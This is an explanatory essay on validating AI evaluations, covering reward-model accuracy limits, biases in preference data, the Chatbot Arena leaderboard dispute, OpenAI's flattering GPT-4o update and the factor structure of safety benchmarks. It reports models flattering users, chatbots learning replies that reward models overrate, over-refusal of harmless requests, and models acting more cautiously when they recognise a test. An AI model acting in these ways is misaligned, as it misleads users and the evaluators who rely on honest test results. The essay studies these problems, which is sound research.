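This gives q = (1 + √0.4) / 2, or about 0.82. A judge who always picked the better reply would match only about 82% of one annotator's labels, because the other 18% are mistakes. To score 88%, a reward model would have to reproduce at least 6 mistakes in every 100 labels. On a large test it could do that only if the mistakes were predictable, for instance because the annotators all tended to favor long replies. Any improvement above 82% would therefore come from fitting the annotators' shared habits more closely.

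| Annotators | Agreement | Score of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| RMB, helpfulness | 70% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, people who labelled training data | 72.6% | 84% |
| InstructGPT, separate group of labellers | 77.3% | 87% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 86% | 92% |

The last column assumes that all annotators are equally accurate, all pairs are equally difficult and mistakes are independent. If some pairs are harder than others, the limit is lower. Suppose 40% of the pairs are obvious and the other 60% are so close that people choose at random. Two annotators would again agree on 70% of pairs, but a perfect judge would match only 70% of the labels. Shared habits also make high agreement misleading. If everybody always picked the longer reply, they would agree every time, even when the longer reply was worse.

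It may also be that neither reply is better and people just have different tastes. In that case, q is the share of people who choose the more popular reply, and 82% is the highest possible score, achieved by always predicting the majority's choice.

Collecting more labels for each pair raises the limit. Under the same assumptions, the majority vote of three annotators who are each right 82% of the time would be right 91% of the time. For one of its checks, *RMB* used only pairs on which all three annotators agreed. Applied to the hypothetical annotators above, that filter would make about 99% of the labels right, but it would keep only 55% of the pairs and remove most of the close decisions.

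### Does a more accurate reward model train a better chatbot?

Developers use benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 to choose a reward model without training a chatbot with each candidate. Whether this works depends on how they use the reward model.

One use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes several replies and the reward model picks the one to show. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 replies to each question from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the replies it picked was 0.87, so RewardBench 2 is a good guide to how well a reward model will do this.

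RewardBench 2 also trained chatbots with 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all brought it to about 60, as long as they suited the chatbot. When the reward model had a different base model from the chatbot's, the results dropped sharply, and even some of the top scorers barely helped. A high benchmark score therefore did not guarantee a good chatbot, although a very low one was a useful warning.

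The two uses probably give different results because training changes the replies. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model ranks replies that the chatbot would have written anyway. During training, the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores highly, including replies that the reward model overrates, and its replies become less like those in the benchmark. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chatbot, warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on replies from a newer version of the chatbot, so Meta gathered fresh preference pairs before each new round of training. A public benchmark with a fixed set of replies goes out of date for the same reason.

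Other research has found the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse chatbots. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between accuracy on a set of human preferences and the quality of the trained chatbots was only 0.366, compared with 0.947 for a stricter score that also checks the reward model's reasons for its choice. However, the reward models were all between 73% and 76% accurate, and such a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the problem the "proxy gap" and reports that a test based on individual users' preferences predicts the results of training better than other benchmarks.

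### What people reward besides quality

A reward model learns anything that helps predict people's choices, whether or not it makes a reply better. Researchers used to look for such influences one at a time, starting from a guess. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched for them automatically in seven datasets.

The researchers converted both replies in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model named each feature based on examples, with names such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

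The table shows some of the results. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's 2022 preference data, Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote on chatbots' replies, and Community Alignment is a set of comparisons made by people in five countries.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
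| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

People in the two older datasets had opposite preferences about refusals, so a developer who mixes the datasets is training on contradictory labels. Many of Anthropic's workers were asked to judge harm, while visitors to Chatbot Arena bring their own requests and presumably want them fulfilled. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the strongest signs of refusal and found that one reply correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one.

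A reward model trained on the Arena votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 of the refusal pairs, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other parts. A fairly small set of votes had caused the reward model to penalize safe replies.

These results show which features correlate with winning, but they don't establish that those features cause it. When the researchers read the examples, people seemed to have rejected advice about sustainability because it was irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject even when it is relevant. Some of the features may also be real improvements, since headings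 and lists often make a long answer easier to read.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen replies were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average, although length is often considered the classic bias. Length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on their own. A small bias can still do harm, because training can make a chatbot show it much more strongly than any reply in the data does.

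Feedback in ordinary conversations has similar problems. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two collections of chats and found that users tended to praise a model when it did not refuse an inappropriate request. Some of the praise came from people trying to talk the model into harmful tasks. A developer who counted all praise as a sign of a good reply would include this praise too.

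### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the bias that matters most for alignment because it can look like helpfulness. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looked for it in 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A regression then predicted people's choices from these features.

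Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, almost as many as the 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Disagreement among annotators may have kept both from doing much better.

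Sharma and colleagues also tested whether corrections are rated above flattery. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comments. One reply agreed with the user, and the other corrected the mistake. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

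This was a deliberately severe test. A similar reward model ranked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, so it was far more persuasive than a typical one. The crowdworkers also couldn't look anything up. But they did not hold the misconceptions, and someone who did might have liked the sycophantic reply even more.

More recent work suggests that the bias in ordinary preference data is weak. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claims were valid and how strongly each reply agreed with them. In the table, the gap is the share of pairs in which the chosen reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column is calculated from the others.

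| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable reply won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is small and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. On valid factual claims, for example, the preference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This weakens the simple explanation that models flatter people because annotators like flattery.

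The paper's figures include an awkward exception. When Arena users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships with other people, the gap was 23.4 points, larger than for any of the valid claims the paper lists. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Somebody who asks a chatbot to confirm that they were right to stop speaking to their sister may be especially keen to hear yes, and a bad answer could do real damage.

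Part of the difference between the datasets comes from the replies annotators had to choose between. In 70% of the pairs in Community Alignment, the two replies were equally agreeable, so annotators had few chances to reward agreement. But even excluding those ties, annotators preferred the more agreeable reply only 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets. The choice of annotators and their instructions may explain the remaining difference.

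### Ranking chatbots by public vote

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses the same kind of choice to rank chatbots directly. A visitor types any prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site feeds the votes into the Bradley-Terry formula, with one score for each model instead of one for each reply. The formula accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, so the site can compare two models even if they were never paired. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins a little over 51%.

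The ranking reflects the voters' tastes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated it after reversing votes against appropriate refusals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. The original ranking accurately recorded voters' choices, but it would have misled anyone who used it to judge how well the models were aligned.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raised the separate problem that companies could choose which of their results the public saw. They examined about two million votes on 243 models. Some companies tested many unreleased versions on the site at once and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

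Picking the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. Researchers demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena disputed much of this. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. It also pointed out that the scores of the identical models had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company exploits random error when it picks the highest score. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score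 about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena replied that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated models vary, and that the researchers had chosen this variation arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in after the release. Arena's argument is stronger for gains due to luck, because more votes reduce random error.

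Collecting more votes doesn't remove the advantage a company gains by choosing between versions that really differ. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. But the "best" version is the one Arena voters like most, and they may prefer it for its formatting or because it refuses less often. The blogger Simon Willison objected that letting companies quietly drop their weaker results gives them an incentive to game the system. Dropping those results also hides how many attempts a good score took.

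The two sides also argued about data. Companies can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total. Arena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. It lists another 29.7% for models with public weights, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

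Singh and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, and its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on Arena data can improve results on a fixed test of 500 prompts with an AI judge. As Arena says, it doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and to state that every company may test several versions. If a company tests more than 10 at once, Arena will label the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. This deals with scores that are high by chance, but Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to make companies publish the results of the versions they drop, and the changes don't require that.

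### The flattering GPT-4o update

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

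The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolates the cause.

Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and the users who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision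 it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test couldn't provide an independent check on the training because both relied on users' approval. People may approve of a flattering reply just because it flatters them. If a model learns to win approval in a way that's bad for users, a test that counts approval will show an improvement. The testers noticed the problem because they asked instead whether the model was behaving as it should.

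OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them. These changes are sensible, but a sycophancy evaluation can only catch the kinds of flattery its designers thought to include.

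Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments from 2026 suggest that thumbs-up data is only one possible cause of sycophancy in a model. Many developers now use AI judges as well as people to score replies in training. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were especially likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They then trained a small Llama model using a judge told either to emphasise or play down each value. Emphasising the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the risk seems to come from how developers describe certain good qualities to the judge.

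The researchers found a larger effect after training. Across 14 models, putting a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. OpenAI had suspected that ChatGPT's memory of a user could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase. The new result makes this suspicion more plausible, though the users were invented and the questions were designed to elicit agreement.

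### What preference data is good for

Despite these problems, preference data covers work that the other materials can't. No answer key exists for a wedding speech, a letter of condolence or advice about whether to move back home. A test suite can't check whether an explanation of a mortgage is clear to someone who has never had one. People can often tell which of two attempts is better even when they can't write down a rule for it. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

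Crowdworkers' choices are noisy, but a reward model can average out some of the noise. On about 320 held-out pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time. They agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model, which was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. Individual mistakes and quirks partly cancel out over tens of thousands of choices, but habits that most annotators share do not, so the tests for refusals and sycophancy are important.

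Good data collection can reduce the shared habits. The weak preference for agreement in Community Alignment suggests that instructions, annotators and the choice of replies all matter. Replies must also differ in the quality that the developer cares about, because annotators can't show a preference for caution when both replies are equally cautious. Movva and colleagues' method can detect whether replies differ in that quality before anyone pays for labels, since it needs only the replies.

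A win rate is good evidence that a particular group of people preferred one model's replies to another's on the prompts they saw. That may be all a company needs to choose between two versions of a writing assistant. To claim that a model is safe or honest, a developer also needs each reply to be judged on its own by people with the time and means to check it.

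## How should the case for validity be argued?

A pass rate, exam score or win rate can be accurate and still not support the claim based on it. Specialists in human testing have disagreed since the 1950s about what a tester must show before treating a score as a measure of intelligence, anxiety or skill. Their four main theories require different evidence, so anyone evaluating an AI has to choose one or combine them.

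### Four theories of validity

Some tests can be checked against an obvious standard. An employer who hires people with a block-sorting test can see whether the high scorers do the job well. A test of anxiety has no such standard, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to validate a test without one. In their theory, a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. The tester derives predictions from the network and checks them.

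Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure anxiety, but it may also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would be upset too. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to their friends and score high on other anxiety tests. In the example, the correlations are 0.45 with friends' ratings and 0.68 with another anxiety test. If it measures ambition, the scores should be related to students' career aims, and they aren't. Cronbach and Meehl would therefore accept the anxiety interpretation, but only as long as its predictions hold up.

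People who define a construct differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who counts only open attacks as aggression and another who includes hidden hostility. Evidence that a test picks up hidden hostility would convince the second psychologist that the test measures aggression and the first that it does not. Two AI developers would have the same problem with "harmlessness" if only one considered a needless refusal harmful.

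Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a single judgement covering both the evidence for an interpretation and the ethical consequences of using the score. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this mixes two incompatible questions, what a score means and whether anyone should use it. A test might measure honesty well and still be an unacceptable way to choose employees. The *Standards* published by the American Educational Research Association and its partners take a position in between, where a bad consequence counts against an interpretation only if it comes from a fault in the test. An example is a hiring test that requires sophisticated reading for a job that needs very little.

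*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validation as an argument. The tester sets out the inferences that lead from a test-taker's answers to the final claim, along with the assumptions behind each one, and then judges whether the whole argument is plausible. The inferences are usually scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed the strictest theory of validity in 2004. Under it, a test is valid for measuring a quality only if the quality exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand. The number of teeth a small child has may correlate with vocabulary, since both grow with age, but it isn't a valid measure of vocabulary because learning words doesn't cause teeth to grow.

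### Which theory suits language models?

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues for Cronbach and Meehl's theory in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Borsboom's theory would require researchers to show that something like "reasoning" exists inside a model and causes its answers. So far, researchers who study models' inner workings have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris or addition. A strict follower of Borsboom might conclude that people should stop attributing capabilities to models. Freiesleben thinks this would give up a useful way of describing and predicting what models do.

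Freiesleben objects that under Kane's approach, an evaluator can list every inference from a reasoning benchmark to a claim about reasoning without explaining what reasoning is. With a network, the evaluator has to explain it. Freiesleben borrows one from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a number series and solving logic puzzles. Reasoning ability should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The evaluator builds a benchmark for each narrow task, combines the results into a reasoning score and checks whether the scores of many models show the predicted pattern.

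If models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest, then either the benchmarks are poor or the theory doesn't fit models. There is no rule for deciding which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature.

Language models make such networks easier to test, because a model can take hundreds of tests, while a psychologist would have to bring the same people back again and again. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures against a network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

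The weak point is the reliance on a theory about humans. Freiesleben accepts that this theory may need revising for models, and the evidence on measurement invariance suggests that it will. If different things are hard for models than for people, a good benchmark could fail to match the human network.

The best argument for Kane's approach is that it starts from the claim somebody wants to make. A company deciding whether to let a model fix bugs needs to know whether the patches will be good, but it doesn't need a theory of coding ability. Kane's approach also requires less evidence when the claim is modest. And a company can't determine from any pattern of correlations how many unsafe replies are too many.

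The two approaches are compatible. Kane accepts that claims about abstract qualities typically need a network, and Freiesleben accepts that networks would benefit from Kane's approach once the legal and ethical uses of scores become the main concern. For reused artifacts, Kane's chain is the better starting point because the main uncertainty is whether material made for one purpose is suitable for another. An evaluator can add a network when the claim is about an abstract quality such as reasoning or honesty.

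A weakness of Kane's approach is that a clever writer can make almost any chain of inferences sound reasonable. Cronbach and Meehl had already complained about testers who offered "a finespun network of rationalizations" instead of validation. The best protection is to name a rival explanation at every step and look for evidence that would favour it.

Borsboom's theory can help with this, because a single cause is easier to refute than to prove. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HarmBench, a set of prompts written to get harmful replies from a model. If one tendency to refuse caused all the results, a single number for each model should predict which prompts it handles safely. The researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the results from 81 AI models on 398 prompts and predicted the rest.

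The best version with one number per model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72%. A version with three numbers per model, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, gave it about 77%. The copyright prompts stood out most, probably because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it has memorised it. Without those prompts, separating the other two kinds raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. HarmBench's total score therefore doesn't measure a single tendency to refuse, but the score without the copyright prompts comes fairly close.

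### From the old purpose to the new claim

Suppose a company that maintains Python software is considering letting a model fix bugs without human review. The model has passed 90% of the tasks in a benchmark made from open-source projects' tests.

The argument should begin with the tests' original purpose and population. Maintainers used these tests, along with their own review, to judge changes by developers who knew the project. The company has to show that its use of the tests is valid without that knowledge and review. The *Standards* place this responsibility on whoever proposes the new use, not on the open-source developers, who never said that their tests could measure an AI model.

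The evaluator then states the new claim, specifying the model version, the agent software, the type of work and the decision it will inform. A claim such as "With this agent software, the model correctly fixes at least 80% of the bugs our users report" is useful because it could turn out to be false, whereas "The model is good at coding" is too vague to test.

Scoring is the inference from what the model produced to the mark it received. The rival explanation for a mark is that the grader rewards something other than a correct fix. The company can check this by asking developers to review a random sample of passes and failures without seeing the marks. Bean and colleagues advise testing separately whether a model can produce a required answer format, and allowing retries, so that a formatting slip isn't mistaken for a lack of ability.

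Answer keys need the same scrutiny. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, are faulty. In one case the key accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". They also report that DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%, and its rank from ninth to second of 11 models, after the faulty questions were removed. But removing 8.8% of the questions could raise a score of 80.9% to 88.7% at most, so something else must have changed too.

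Generalisation is the inference from these tasks to other tasks of the same kind. The model may instead have succeeded by luck or by memorising the answers. To test for this, the company can run each task several times, calculate a margin of error and add new tasks from the same projects. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

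Extrapolation goes beyond the kind of task in the test to the work the company cares about. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, uses school qualifications to explain how this differs from generalisation. A pupil's result should represent performance on the tasks that the examiners could reasonably have set from the syllabus, which is generalisation. People also expect it to indicate ability in the wider subject, which is extrapolation.

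A rival explanation for the model's high score is that the benchmark tasks all come with a clear report and a test, which makes them easier than the company's own bugs. Trying the model on those bugs and having the company's maintainers judge the results would settle this better than adding more benchmark tasks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

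The last inference is the decision, and an accurate prediction may not be enough to justify it. The *Standards* give the example of a test that correctly predicts which children will do well in kindergarten. A school district might use it to keep low scorers out, but those children might benefit most from going. Similarly, a model that fixes 80% of bugs could save the company a lot of work if somebody reviews its patches, but do serious damage if nobody does. If the trial goes well, one rival explanation is that staff quietly corrected the model's mistakes, in which case the benefit would disappear without their review.

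Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for missing evidence for another. For example, a flawless grader gives no information about bugs that aren't in the benchmark.

### Five kinds of evidence and a checklist

The *Standards* sort evidence into five kinds, any of which may support more than one step of the argument.

| Kind of evidence | What to check in a reused artifact |
|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the old tasks cover the work named in the new claim |
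| Response processes | How the model reached its answers and how the grader marked them |
| Internal structure | Whether the items go together in the way the claim implies |
| Relations to other variables | Whether the scores agree with maintainers' decisions, patients' outcomes or other tests |
| Consequences | Whether using the score brings the benefits that people expect |

Response processes, the ways test-takers arrive at their answers, are easy to overlook because a score doesn't show them. A maths test meant to measure reasoning fails if pupils can answer by following a memorised procedure. An evaluator can search a coding model's written reasoning for details it must have recalled, such as the name of an option the prompt never mentions. The *Standards* apply the same idea to graders. Handwriting shouldn't affect the mark for an essay's content, and the length of a reply shouldn't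 affect an AI judge's score unless length matters to the claim.

Evidence about other variables can come from experiments as well as correlations. Cronbach and Meehl discuss pupils who are coached before a test. If coaching improves both their scores and their schoolwork, the scores reflect something real, but if only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. An AI developer could run a similar experiment by training a model on tasks like those in a benchmark and then checking whether it also improves at ordinary work.

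The 2014 edition of the *Standards* was written for testing people. In 2024, AERA announced the committee that is revising it (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*).

For benchmarks that reuse a dataset, Bean and colleagues offer a shorter checklist with four items:

- Document whether the benchmark adapts an earlier dataset or benchmark.
- Analyse and report the relevant strengths and limitations of the earlier work.
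- Report performance on the new benchmark and compare it with performance on the original.
- Explain the changes and how they improve construct validity.

OpenAI followed the third item when it reported GPT-4o's scores on both SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified. The item works less well for material that was never a benchmark, because no earlier model results exist. An evaluator who reuses an exam can instead compare the model with the original candidates, and one who reuses moderation records can have new moderators rejudge a sample. None of the four items covers the decision the score will inform, so the checklist can't replace the full argument.

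### When bigger models do better at everything

Two common statistical checks come directly from Cronbach and Meehl's theory. Tests of the same construct should agree closely with each other (convergent evidence) and less closely with tests of different constructs (discriminant evidence).

These checks can put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variance the two share, here 16%. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the test's variance is irrelevant to it. Suppose the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for creativity. Then at least 36% of the variance is tentatively relevant, so the relevant share lies between 36% and 84%.

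Language models' scores on almost any two tests correlate, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. Suppose that scores for law and for poetry each correlate at 0.8 with model size and have no other connection. They will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An evaluator could easily mistake this for evidence of a shared ability, when it is due to size, just as children with more teeth tend to know more words because they are older.

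Ryan Kearns's structured capabilities model, from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is an attempt to separate size from ability. It combines two older methods. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations between scores. It ignores size, so the main factor it finds in language models often turns out to be a stand-in for size. Scaling laws predict performance from size, but the version that Kearns examines ignores measurement error. The new model puts the pieces in this order:

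model size → capabilities → benchmark scores, with measurement error

Size can therefore affect a capability without being mistaken for it, and a misleading score from a faulty benchmark changes the estimated capability less. Kearns tested this on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. His statistical model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. His method also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method. However, it requires each model's size, which companies often keep secret for their best models.

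In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a version of the same leaderboard. They settled on a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. About 40% of the variation in scores was linked to model size. Raw scores rose with size at rates that varied a lot with the circumstances, but the link between size and the general factor was very stable.

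They also found that a model's submitter accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than its architecture did. Submitters differ in how they train and document their models, so this effect need not come from cheating. A gap between two models may therefore reflect how their makers prepared them as well as how the models were designed. Many entries are also modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

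### What safety benchmarks have in common

The same problem affects safety scores. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared models' safety scores with a summary of their general capability and found that many safety scores mostly tracked capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Later work has found the same pattern in particular benchmarks, including the social bias test that ranks models much as reasoning tests do. But some safety scores follow quite different patterns from one another, so general capability can't explain all of them.

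Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. For each benchmark, they estimated every model's ability with an extended Rasch model that also lets some prompts distinguish between models more sharply than others. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results, in which one factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

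The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness is the most convincing. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward models for refusing harmful requests, and their scores correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its scores correlate negatively with the other two (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more of these harmless ones.

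This makes a simple average of safety scores hard to interpret. A model that refused every request would score 100% on HarmBench, 100% on SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. It would beat a more useful model that scored 65% on all three.

The other two factors are less certain. A different version of the method for choosing the number of factors gave two instead of three, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between the two results. Some groupings are also odd. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but its scores group with those of a health benchmark instead of HarmBench's.

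One rival explanation is that the factors partly reflect how the replies were graded. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as the grader. Both in the contextual harm group use string matching, which looks for set phrases in a reply. The two in the truthfulness group use other kinds of trained scoring program. Grading the same replies with a different method would show whether the same groups still appear.

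The eight benchmarks also don't include a test of general capability. The near-zero correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness shows that the two are different, but not whether truthfulness is partly general knowledge.

A model might also behave more safely because it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for this in the pattern of a model's results, since a model that handles difficult prompts safely but fails easy ones is suspicious. To test this check, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious, either throughout the test or only in certain cases. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of normal models, the check caught 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious about only one category of harm. It caught only 35% of the runs in which a model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary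 strict one. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of these runs. But these models were following an instruction, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

Even a perfect factor analysis couldn't establish how strict a model should be, because the correct response depends on context and values. Truong and colleagues leave safety out of their roadmap for this reason. An evaluator has to defend the chosen level of strictness separately.

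### A worked case

Suppose a chatbot company keeps a log of users' conversations with its current model that its safety filter has flagged. Staff use the log to find and stop abuse. The company wants to reuse it to claim that a new model will meet its release limit of fewer than 50 unsafe replies per million in ordinary use. It picks 1,000 flagged conversations at random, has the new model write the next reply in each, and sends the replies to an AI grader, which marks 20 (2%) as unsafe.

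The company first checks whether the result generalises to other flagged conversations. With a sample of 1,000, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points either way, so a different sample from the same log would probably have given a broadly similar result.

For scoring, it needs to know how often the grader is wrong. Staff have checked some replies by hand and estimate that the grader catches 70% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones. The reported rate is a mixture of the two:

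reported rate = 0.70 × true rate + 0.005 × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (0.02 − 0.005) / (0.70 − 0.005) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%

The correction makes little difference here, but only because the errors nearly cancel out. Of the 20 flagged replies, about 5 are safe, and the grader missed 6 or 7 unsafe ones. The margin of error grows to about 1.25 points, because the company has to divide it by 0.695 as well.

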